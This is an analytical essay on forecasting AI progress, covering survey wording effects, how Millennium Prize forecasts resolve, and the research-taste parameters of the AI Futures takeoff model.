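Two forecasters can give the same probability of an AI bestseller while disagreeing widely about whether AI will equal the best novelists by 2030. One thinks AI has only a 10 per cent chance of equalling them, and puts the chance of a bestseller at 50 per cent if it does and 30 per cent if it doesn't. That gives 5 + 27, or 32 per cent. The other puts the chance of equalling the best at 60 per cent but expects readers to resist AI novels, and so puts the chance of a bestseller at 40 per cent if AI equals the best and 20 per cent if it doesn't. That gives 24 + 8, also 32 per cent.

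A forecast can therefore go wrong if the forecaster misjudges AI progress, if the target is so vague that people estimate different things, or if the substitute for the target is easier or harder to reach than the target itself.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports forecasts from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The researchers answered in October 2023, but the journal version appeared in October 2025. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, held another in 2024, and its *FAQ* on the method listed the results as "coming soon".

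The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks. Each researcher answered questions about four of them, so each task received about 250 estimates. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get an AI to do it within a year, whether or not the laboratory chose to.

Several of the 39 tasks were substitutes for exceptional achievement. In the arts, they included writing a *New York Times* bestseller and a Top 40 pop song. In mathematics, they included winning the Putnam competition, proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize Problem. The researchers gave all but six of the tasks at least even odds of becoming feasible within ten years. The six included proving publishable theorems, solving a Millennium Prize Problem and writing a machine-learning paper.

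AI systems reached the mathematical milestones by 2026. They have proved many publishable results and helped settle two Millennium Prize Problems, although people chose most of the problems and a mathematician guided the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Putnam milestone requires only that a leading laboratory could build a winner within a year, even if no one enters an AI in the competition, and laboratories with systems this strong surely could. The evidence on machine-learning papers is weaker, since The AI Scientist-v2 passed review only at a workshop.

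The artistic milestones are harder to assess. The blind tests in which experts preferred an AI's prose used passages of up to 450 words, far shorter than a novel. The survey's definition of "feasible" also makes these milestones hard to check. If no AI novel makes the bestseller list, that may be because no laboratory has tried to write one, and an AI novel that does make the list may have sold because of its marketing.

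### All tasks by 2047, all occupations by 2116

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers when AI would overtake people at everything, wording the question in two ways. Some researchers estimated when machines would do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines could do this for every occupation. Both versions excluded work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both concerned feasibility rather than adoption.

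| | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer when asked how many years until a 50 per cent chance | 20 | 70 |
| Median answer when asked for the chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Year in which the average probability reaches 50 per cent | 2047 | 2116 |

The first two rows are raw answers reported in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). For the last row, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

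The 69-year gap is hard to explain as a belief about technology. If an occupation consists of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the forecast date for occupations should be no later than the one for tasks. The survey assigned topics at random, so the two groups of researchers are unlikely to have held very different views about AI.

The remaining differences are in the questions themselves. Before the researchers estimated a date for all occupations, they considered four particular jobs and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, which may have made them think of hard cases. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some may also have thought that an occupation involves more than its tasks. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the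 gap. Since these explanations all concern how people understood the question, nearly all of the 69 years probably comes from wording, though nobody has measured how much each difference contributes.

Another change of wording had a large effect on answers to the question about tasks. Researchers who named a year for a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

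Adamczewski found that the date for tasks has been reported far more widely than the date for occupations. Quoting only 2047, the date for tasks, leaves out the researchers who were asked about occupations, whose answers were more sceptical, possibly because of how the question was worded. Adamczewski combines both versions and gets a 20 per cent chance by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103, and recommends quoting a range instead of a single year. Even a range doesn't show how much the researchers disagree, since their probabilities for all occupations by 2080 or 2100 form one large cluster near zero and another near 100 per cent.

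### The Millennium Prize forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of specialists in computer science, economics, industry and policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, with 339 experts. In one question, experts estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by certain dates.

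The median expert gave 60 per cent for the end of 2040, with a quarter of the experts above 81 per cent and a quarter below 30. For the end of 2030, the experts' median was 20.4 per cent, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The panel's superforecasters, who did very well in earlier forecasting tournaments, had almost the same median, 20.5 per cent.

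OpenAI published its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, little more than a year after the panel answered. But the answer to LEAP's question is "Yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that someone has found a solution. A majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without the AI.

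The criterion mentions a report, not a prize, so a clear public statement from the Clay Mathematics Institute might be enough. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, interpreted "solved" more strictly, to mean that a solution had met Clay's conditions for the prize. Under Clay's *Millennium Prize Rules*, at least two years must pass after publication in a qualifying outlet, and Clay must decide that mathematicians generally accept the solution.

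On Mayland's reading, the answer for the end of 2027 must be "No", because a proof published in late 2026 can't qualify before late 2028. The answer for 2030 depends on how quickly Clay acts. Mayland notes that in the only earlier case, the Poincaré conjecture, seven years passed between publication and Clay's announcement. A similar wait would delay recognition of the 2026 proofs until 2033, making the answer "No" for 2030 and "Yes" for 2040.

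In December 2026 Clay was still undecided about the Riemann prize. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Clay's president called the proof "an announcement of historic significance", but this praise doesn't clearly count as a report that the problem is solved. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize, so it has less reason to seek publication in an outlet that Clay recognises.

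The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, shows how much this matters. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where "Yes" counts as 1 and "No" as 0, so lower scores are better. If the 2030 question resolves "Yes", a forecast of 20.4 per cent scores 0.63, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent. If the question resolves "No" because Clay is slow, the same 20.4 per cent forecast scores 0.04.

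Mayland himself gave 2 per cent for 2027, mainly because of the two-year rule, then 40 per cent for 2030 and 80 per cent for 2040. The biggest influence on his forecast was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Hassabis was only a few months out, though another company solved one first. Mayland suggested that Clay's rules might explain why other panellists gave lower figures for 2030. If so, some of them may have expected AI to find a proof by then but not expected Clay to recognise it in time.

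### The same proofs under other criteria

Other forecasting questions about the Millennium Prize Problems have different requirements. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The median prediction of its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Mantic's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* lets people train and prompt the model, but the complete argument must come from the AI.

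| Question | Riemann hypothesis | Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP | Counts if Clay reports a solution and the specialists agree that AI was essential | The same |
| Metaculus | Probably doesn't count, because a mathematician guided the work | May count once a journal publishes it |
| Mantic | Probably doesn't count, for the same reason | May count once a journal publishes it or Clay accepts it |

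The Riemann hypothesis is more famous, but its proof meets fewer of the criteria. Even the Navier–Stokes proof may not count as independent work, because the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper describes the result as joint work by mathematicians and AI models.

LEAP's test of "substantial" help has a different weakness, because it requires the specialists to judge whether people could have produced the solution without the AI. Social impact is hard to estimate because it depends on the same kind of counterfactual. The test is easiest to apply when the human contributor describes the AI's role openly. For example, IBTimes Australia reports Alpöge as saying that Claude made technical advances beyond Alpöge's own command of some of the mathematics.

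Another question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), doesn't specify a date. In late 2025, 230 forecasters put the chance at 38 per cent. We can't tell from this figure how soon they expected a solution, because someone who expected people to solve a problem first would give a low number however fast AI was improving.

### LEAP's three scenarios

Another LEAP question described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI can write a novel good enough for a Pulitzer or Booker Prize, make an album as good as a Grammy winner, complete years of research in days, weeks or months, and outperform every freelance software engineer. Robots can also work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing. In the "slow" scenario, AI writes respectable short stories but rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems.

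A scenario that combines so many achievements is difficult to judge because some could happen without the others. AI might write prizewinning novels by 2030 while robots still can't repair a tap. The panellists had to choose the scenario that matched best overall, so their answers would depend on how much weight they each gave to fiction, research and robotics. The slow scenario's description of difficult problems is already wrong for mathematics in 2026, but its description of household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes could still be right.

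The experts estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. Their average estimates were 23 per cent for the rapid scenario and 28 per cent for the slow one, but Murphy and colleagues first reported these as the chances of each scenario happening. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, compared this to misreading an election forecast. A prediction that a candidate will get 55 per cent of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55 per cent chance of winning.

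The formula for substitutes also gives the expected share of panellists choosing "rapid" as p × a + (1 − p) × b, where p is the chance of rapid progress, a is the share who would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and b is the share who would choose it if progress were not. The table shows what an answer of 23 per cent could mean.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress isn't rapid | Implied chance of rapid progress |
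|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

In the top row, where the panel is unanimous and always right, the published figure equals the respondent's own probability. Many respondents may also have answered a simpler question than the one asked. titotal reports in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that one superforecaster admitted doing so. The answers are therefore probably a mixture of probabilities and predicted shares, which nobody can separate afterwards.

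By early December 2025, the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of LEAP panellists to say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The institute defended the design, saying that researchers can score a prediction about a future vote, whereas people may never agree on which scenario came true. The lead researcher, Ezra Karger, also argued that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's five main findings. titotal accepts that the rest of the report stands, but would have asked directly for the probability of each scenario and added separate questions that researchers could score.

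Bouchard originally complained that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, so it may have pushed respondents towards higher expectations. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers worlds slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought AI had already reached it in 2025. Bouchard, commenting on titotal's post, put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2030 at well below one in 1,000. These readers disagree so much about the same description that they can't all have the same target in mind.

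### Which error was it?

It is easiest to tell that forecasters misjudged progress when nobody disputes the target. In late 2025, LEAP's experts predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Their median forecast was 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was only five problems out of 15, so it may exaggerate the improvement in programming ability. But the experts were forecasting the score itself, and it reached 33 per cent about five years earlier than their median forecast.

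The mathematical milestones in the 2023 survey are a similar case. Researchers expected AI to take more than ten years to become able to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, but it took about three. Clay's prize rules can't explain that error, because the survey question was only about feasibility.

The gap between 2047 and 2116 is the clearest case of a vague target. The researchers answered in the same month, with the same evidence about AI, so misjudged progress can't explain the gap, and both dates can't be right if they refer to the same event. LEAP's rapid scenario also has a vague target, because nobody defined "Booker Prize-calibre". Its use of a vote among panellists is a second problem, because the vote is a poor substitute for what AI can do and can differ from it.

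The Millennium Prize question has an unusually precise target, but Clay's recognition, which stands in for that target, is harder to achieve. If the institute accepts a prompt statement from Clay, the panel's 20 per cent forecast for 2030 will look like a misjudgment of progress. If it waits for the prize conditions to be met, the forecast may prove right for a reason unrelated to AI's ability.

The institute could have avoided this by asking separately for the chance that AI would help produce a correct proof by 2030 and the chance that Clay would recognise such a proof in time. A panellist who answered 60 per cent and one third would still have put the chance of both at 20 per cent, but the proofs of 2026 would already have settled the first question.

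## Forecasting models that use the human range as an input

Some forecasting models use the distance between ordinary and outstanding people as a numerical input. They therefore require a measure of that distance, whereas forecasting when AI will match the best people requires only a ranking. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the main example, the AI Futures Model, which estimates when AI will take over the research that improves AI and how fast AI will improve afterwards. Its developers released the model in December 2025 and updated it in August 2026.

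### Where research taste enters

The model measures AI progress in effective compute, the amount of computing power (compute) that a developer would need to train an equally capable AI with present-day methods. Effective compute grows when a company uses more chips and when its researchers find better methods. Thomas Kwa, an AI researcher who discussed the model with its developers, summarised its equations in a reply to their post. For better methods, they are

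research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth of S = S^(1 − β) × research effort

Here S is software efficiency, the capability a company gets from a given amount of compute, and β is how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and on the compute available for experiments. Doubling that compute raises throughput by at most 57 per cent, because of diminishing returns. Doubling taste doubles research effort, because the company then learns twice as much from each experiment. Once AI has made coding labour abundant, improving taste is the main way left to speed up research without buying more chips.

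Two parameters describe taste. The median-to-top taste multiplier, M, is the top researcher's taste divided by the median researcher's. In the 2025 version M was 3.7, and the top researcher was at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median. Someone z standard deviations above the median has

taste = M^(z / 3.1)

times the median, so one standard deviation is worth a factor of about 1.5. The other parameter, the taste slope, sets how many of these human standard deviations an AI gains as effective compute grows. When an AI's taste exceeds that of some researchers, it replaces them, and the company's taste is the average of those who remain.

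The developers define their milestones partly by these distances.

| Milestone | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Has research taste equal to the top human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Leads the company's top researcher by twice that researcher's lead over the median |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
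| Artificial Superintelligence | Leads the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

### Superintelligence as twice a distance

The developers require a superintelligence to outperform everyone by a margin "2x greater than the gap between the best humans and the median professional". They define the "median professional" as the median person who would result from training everyone who took the SAT, an American university entrance test, to do the task. This keeps the standard from varying with how selective each profession is, but nobody has trained such a group to write novels or run charities.

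The condition for superintelligence also requires an interval scale for each task, and the choice of scale can change whether an AI meets it. Suppose the median researcher's taste is 1 and the best researcher's is 3.7. Subtracting gives the best researcher a lead of 2.7 over the median, so an AI with twice that lead over the best researcher would need a taste of 9.1. Counting standard deviations, as the developers do, raises the requirement to 3.7³, or about 51.

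A forecaster can convert people's ranks on any task into standard deviations, but only up to the best person ranked. The best of 1,000 novelists would be 3.1 standard deviations above the median, even if nobody could say how much better that novelist's books were. An AI that outranks all 1,000 could be at 4 standard deviations or at 9, and nobody could tell from the ranking which. A larger population would not help much, because 9 standard deviations corresponds to one person in about 9 billion billion.

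For art, Elo ratings from blind comparisons would come closest to an interval scale. If experts preferred the best novelist's passages to a median professional's 76 per cent of the time, the best novelist would lead by 200 points. A superintelligent novelist would then need a further 400 points, so experts would have to prefer its passages to the best novelist's 91 per cent of the time. They would have to agree that often about two superb passages, although judges tend to agree least about excellent work. The result would apply only to passages, not whole novels, and only to those judges.

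Social impact has a ratio scale if one counts only lives saved, but the definition is still ambiguous because the difference between people can be measured by subtraction or as a ratio. Suppose a median benefactor saves 10 lives and the best saves 1 million. By subtraction, a superintelligent benefactor would have to save about 3 million. By ratio, the best saves 100,000 times as many as the median, so the AI would have to save 10 billion times as many as the best. That is 10 million billion lives, over a million times the number of people alive.

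The AI Futures Model calculates ability at AI research and converts this into general ability, a step that its developers call very rough. It does not measure art or social impact. In the earlier *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) guessed how much further an AI would have to improve to get from superintelligent research to superintelligence at everything. Their median was 1.5 times the previous jump, with an 80 per cent interval from 0.3 to 7.5. They estimated that humans working without AI, on a fixed supply of chips, would need 95 years to close this gap, with an interval from 2.4 years to a million. A date from such a model for AI surpassing the best novelists therefore combines a date for AI research with a guess about how well the ability will transfer.

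### Where the numbers come from

For their 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare a version of their company where everyone was as good as the best researcher with one where everyone was as good as the median. The two forecasters expected research to go four times as fast in the better company. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times, including a factor of 3.25 for research taste alone.

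The choice of comparison group also matters here. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the median researcher at a leading company has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly ten times. On those figures, the company's top researcher has between about 10 and 33 times the taste of the worldwide median.

For the later model, the developers cite a survey of 12 people, which they say readers should take "with a huge grain of salt". They used it to check whether each standard deviation is worth the same factor throughout the upper half of the human range. The factor per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top was 1.01 times the factor between the median and the top if the respondents had 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 times if they had 100 in mind. This is weak evidence for the formula within the human range, since it rests on 12 opinions.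 It is not evidence for the formula at 9 standard deviations, because none of the respondents can have met such a researcher.

The developers estimated the taste slope from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various measures, the kind of evidence AI Impacts collected for chess and Go. In August 2026 they revised both parameters, partly because of early results from P-Zero Research, an organisation that tests AI systems' research taste.

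| Forecaster | Multiplier, M | Taste slope |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland, before the update | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Eli Lifland, after the update | 4 | 2.3 |
| Brendan Halstead | 4.35 | 2.69 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | About 4 | 3 |

The three forecasters give similar multipliers, but they work together and draw on much of the same evidence, so their agreement doesn't show that the multipliers are accurate.

### What the multiplier does beyond the human range

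Small errors in M grow quickly when the model extrapolates beyond the best human. If the best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median and an AI is 9 above, the AI's taste is M^(9/3), or M³, times the median. That multiple is about 51 if M is 3.7, but 8 if M is 2 and 1,000 if M is 10. In his summary of the model, Kwa said he had "no idea" whether a mind at 9 standard deviations would find ideas 50 times better.

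The multiplier also affects whether improvement speeds up or slows down. Suppose that compute and coding stay fixed, so that only taste improves. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. Taste is then proportional to S^m, and the equation for software efficiency becomes

growth rate of S ∝ S^(m − β)

Each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if m is greater than β and slows down if m is smaller. The developers call the first case a taste-only singularity.

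With Lifland's median values in 2025, β was 0.315 and m was 0.248, so each doubling took about 20 per cent longer than the last. Because m is proportional to the taste slope and to the logarithm of M, we can calculate the effect of changing M alone. The last column assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| Multiplier, M | Taste at 9 standard deviations, relative to the median | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for five doublings |
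|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.6 | 77 years |
| 3.7 | 51 | 1.2 | 7.5 years |
| 4 | 64 | 1.15 | 6.7 years |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.82 | 3.5 years |

Progress switches from slowing to accelerating at a multiplier of about 5.3, which is less than 1.5 times the 2025 estimate. The opinions of eight or 12 people can't rule out a multiplier that high. The slope matters just as much. With M at 4, progress slows under Lifland's new slope of 2.3, with each doubling taking 7 per cent longer than the last, but accelerates under Kokotajlo's slope of 3, with each doubling taking 11 per cent less time.

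Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses a similar unit and estimates that AI gains about one human standard deviation for every tenfold increase in effective compute. The estimate is based partly on how much better GPT-4 did than GPT-3.5 on exams with a known spread of human scores. Lifland's 2025 values imply a gain of about 1.35 standard deviations. If one standard deviation is right and the other values stay the same, each doubling would take 64 per cent longer than the last. Redwood's author calls the method messy, partly because the standard deviations come from exams taken by a broad population rather than by experts in a field.

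The full model is less extreme than these calculations. In it, compute keeps growing and AI coders keep improving. The developers also put a limit on taste, which rises more slowly than the formula implies as it nears that limit. They consider the formula a good approximation only around the human range. In their earlier forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland thought an AI at the limits of intelligence might choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as the best humans. A limit that high would barely affect any row of the table.

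One of their arguments for so much headroom is that a thousand or a million Earths would contain someone with perhaps ten times the taste of today's best researcher. The later model's distribution implies a smaller figure. The best of 1,000 researchers is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and the best of a billion is 6.0. With M at 3.7, the best of a billion has only about 3.4 times the taste of the best of 1,000. A factor of ten would require taste to be more heavy-tailed than it is in the model.

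### Two readings of AI's research taste

P-Zero Research published its test, *TasteVal*, in October 2026. It consists of eight open-ended problems like those that leading AI developers work on. Each contestant, human or AI, designs experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent runs the experiments, so coding skill doesn't affect the comparison. A contestant who reaches an expert's score with half the experimental compute has, by definition, twice the taste. This gives taste a ratio scale, at least for these eight problems.

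When the AI Futures developers updated their model in August, they had heard only that Claude Opus 5 matched experts. Its successor, Opus 5.5, has since beaten the expert baseline by a factor of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt.

The factor of 2.3 can't be used directly in the AI Futures Model, because a saving in compute is worth less there than an equal gain in taste. Under the model's diminishing returns, 2.3 times the compute raises research effort by a factor of at most 1.7. A second adjustment raises the estimate, because the baseline is the best of about three attempts per problem, and the best of three people is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the median. With both adjustments, and assuming P-Zero's 24 experts are typical of a leading company, Opus 5.5 would be about 2.1 standard deviations above the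 median researcher. The confidence interval alone gives a range of 1.1 to 3.1, and the top researcher is at 3.1.

P-Zero also measured how fast AI's taste is improving, using two scales. The best models' taste has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025 when measured by compute saved, but performance measured by final scores doubles every 14.6 months, with no sign of a recent acceleration.

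Both rates come from the same models on the same eight problems. Neither is exactly what the AI Futures Model means by taste, but a forecaster might use either one to estimate m. Suppose effective compute grows 13-fold a year, or 3.7 doublings. If taste doubles every 3 months, m is 1.1, far above the 0.315 needed for progress to accelerate, and each doubling would take about 0.6 times as long as the last. If taste doubles every 14.6 months, m is 0.22, and each doubling would take about a third longer than the last.

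*TasteVal* gives contestants their problems, so it can't show whether AI chooses good ones. AI does worse on tests that involve choosing. Anthropic's TASTE measures how well models agree with experienced safety researchers about which proposals are better, and nearly all the models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

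Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature published up to 2025, and compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the human work but were much worse at matching its concrete approaches. This is weaker evidence of poor taste, because a proposal can differ from what people did next and still be better.

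AI agents have also failed at whole research projects. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' human authors rejected both results. They found some of the agents' initial ideas impressive, but the agents soon dropped them based on poor or synthetic data and never fundamentally changed course. The experiment can't show how often agents fail, because it covered only two papers and the reviewers knew they were judging an AI's work and might have preferred their own approach.

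A forecaster who relies on *TasteVal* should expect little or no delay between an AI that can do all the coding and one that matches the top researchers. Halstead also took P-Zero's early results as a sign that full automation of coding is nearer, since human-level taste had come sooner than expected. One who relies on TASTE should expect a longer delay, during which people choose the problems and AI runs the experiments. Each forecaster could be right about a different skill, but the AI Futures Model has only one number for taste, so it can't represent an AI that designs experiments like a top researcher and picks problems like a beginner.

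### What might follow if AI matches top researchers

Forecasters disagree about how much faster progress would become if AI matched the best researchers. In a 2025 pilot survey, the Forecasting Research Institute and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, asked ten superforecasters and eight people with experience of AI research or forecasting how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The survey defined this as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

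| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects by 2027 | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition more than doubled the superforecasters' estimate but hardly changed the experts'. The experts may already have expected such an AI by 2027, or may have thought it would not speed up progress much. They thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not only under the stronger condition that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained sceptical even under that condition.

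Kokotajlo and Lifland, by contrast, expected an AI equal to the best researchers, but much faster and available in many copies, to speed up software progress by a factor of 25. The two forecasts are closer than they look, because METR asked about overall progress, which also depends on how quickly companies can obtain chips, and required two years of acceleration before 2029. But the survey shows that people can agree that AI has reached the top human level and still disagree about whether anything dramatic will follow.

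The groups differed even more about the effects on society. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5 per cent for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the experts' was above 18 per cent. A gap remained when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. METR warns that the sample is small and unrepresentative, and that answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

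### Are such models useful despite weak inputs?

The AI Futures Model's developers say that nobody should trust it completely, and that only some of its values come from data while the rest are intuitive guesses. They defend it mainly by arguing that anyone who forecasts AI has to make such guesses, and that a model makes them visible. Critics can then check the guesses, which they can't do when a forecaster simply names a year. Readers who disagree with a value can change it on the project's website and see how the forecast changes.

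Writing the assumptions down has already exposed mistakes. While building the new model, the developers found that in their previous one they had implicitly assumed that software improvements never get harder to find. Correcting this and other problems made their median date for full automation of coding about three to five years later, a bigger change than any new evidence about AI had caused. Forecasters can also use a model to find which measurements would be most valuable. The taste slope strongly affects the time from automated coding to superintelligence, so a test like *TasteVal* is worth the effort.

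Some of the model's conclusions don't depend on research taste. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a simpler version that Kwa built with eight parameters instead of 33. This version leaves out research taste as a separate skill and makes several deliberately cautious assumptions, but still predicts that AI will automate 99 per cent of AI research in about 2032. This suggests that a forecaster can estimate when AI will take over research without knowing how far the best researchers are above the median.

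The simpler model is only weak confirmation, however. Kwa wrote it in about 15 hours, based it on the AI Futures Model, and took many of its values from other forecasting models and from asking around. If those forecasters share a mistake, the simpler model probably contains it too. It also can't replace the original for predicting what happens after AI takes over research, because superhuman taste would have its largest effect then.

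The strongest argument against the AI Futures Model is that a doubtful assumption can change its outputs more than anything observed about AI. METR reports that in the 2025 version, one parameter for how quickly AI masters longer coding tasks could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The developers have since reduced their reliance on that parameter. The taste parameters have a similar effect at the next stage, where progress can speed up or slow down depending on which plausible values are chosen for M and the slope.

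Kwa also questions how the model combines people. The model averages researchers' taste to get a company's taste, so the best few in 1,000 contribute only 3.7 times a few thousandths of the total. In practice they may set the direction for everyone else, so their taste could matter far more. Lifland agreed that a different way of combining researchers would be a simple improvement, but said the team had not had time to make it. A more realistic version would have to track how much compute each person and AI gets for experiments.

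The forecasters themselves don't fully rely on the model. With Lifland's values, the median simulation takes about five years to go from automated coding to superintelligence. His own median estimate is about two years, mainly because the model omits the effects of AI on chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo says he trusts the model less for this period than for the years before it, because an intelligence explosion is so poorly understood.
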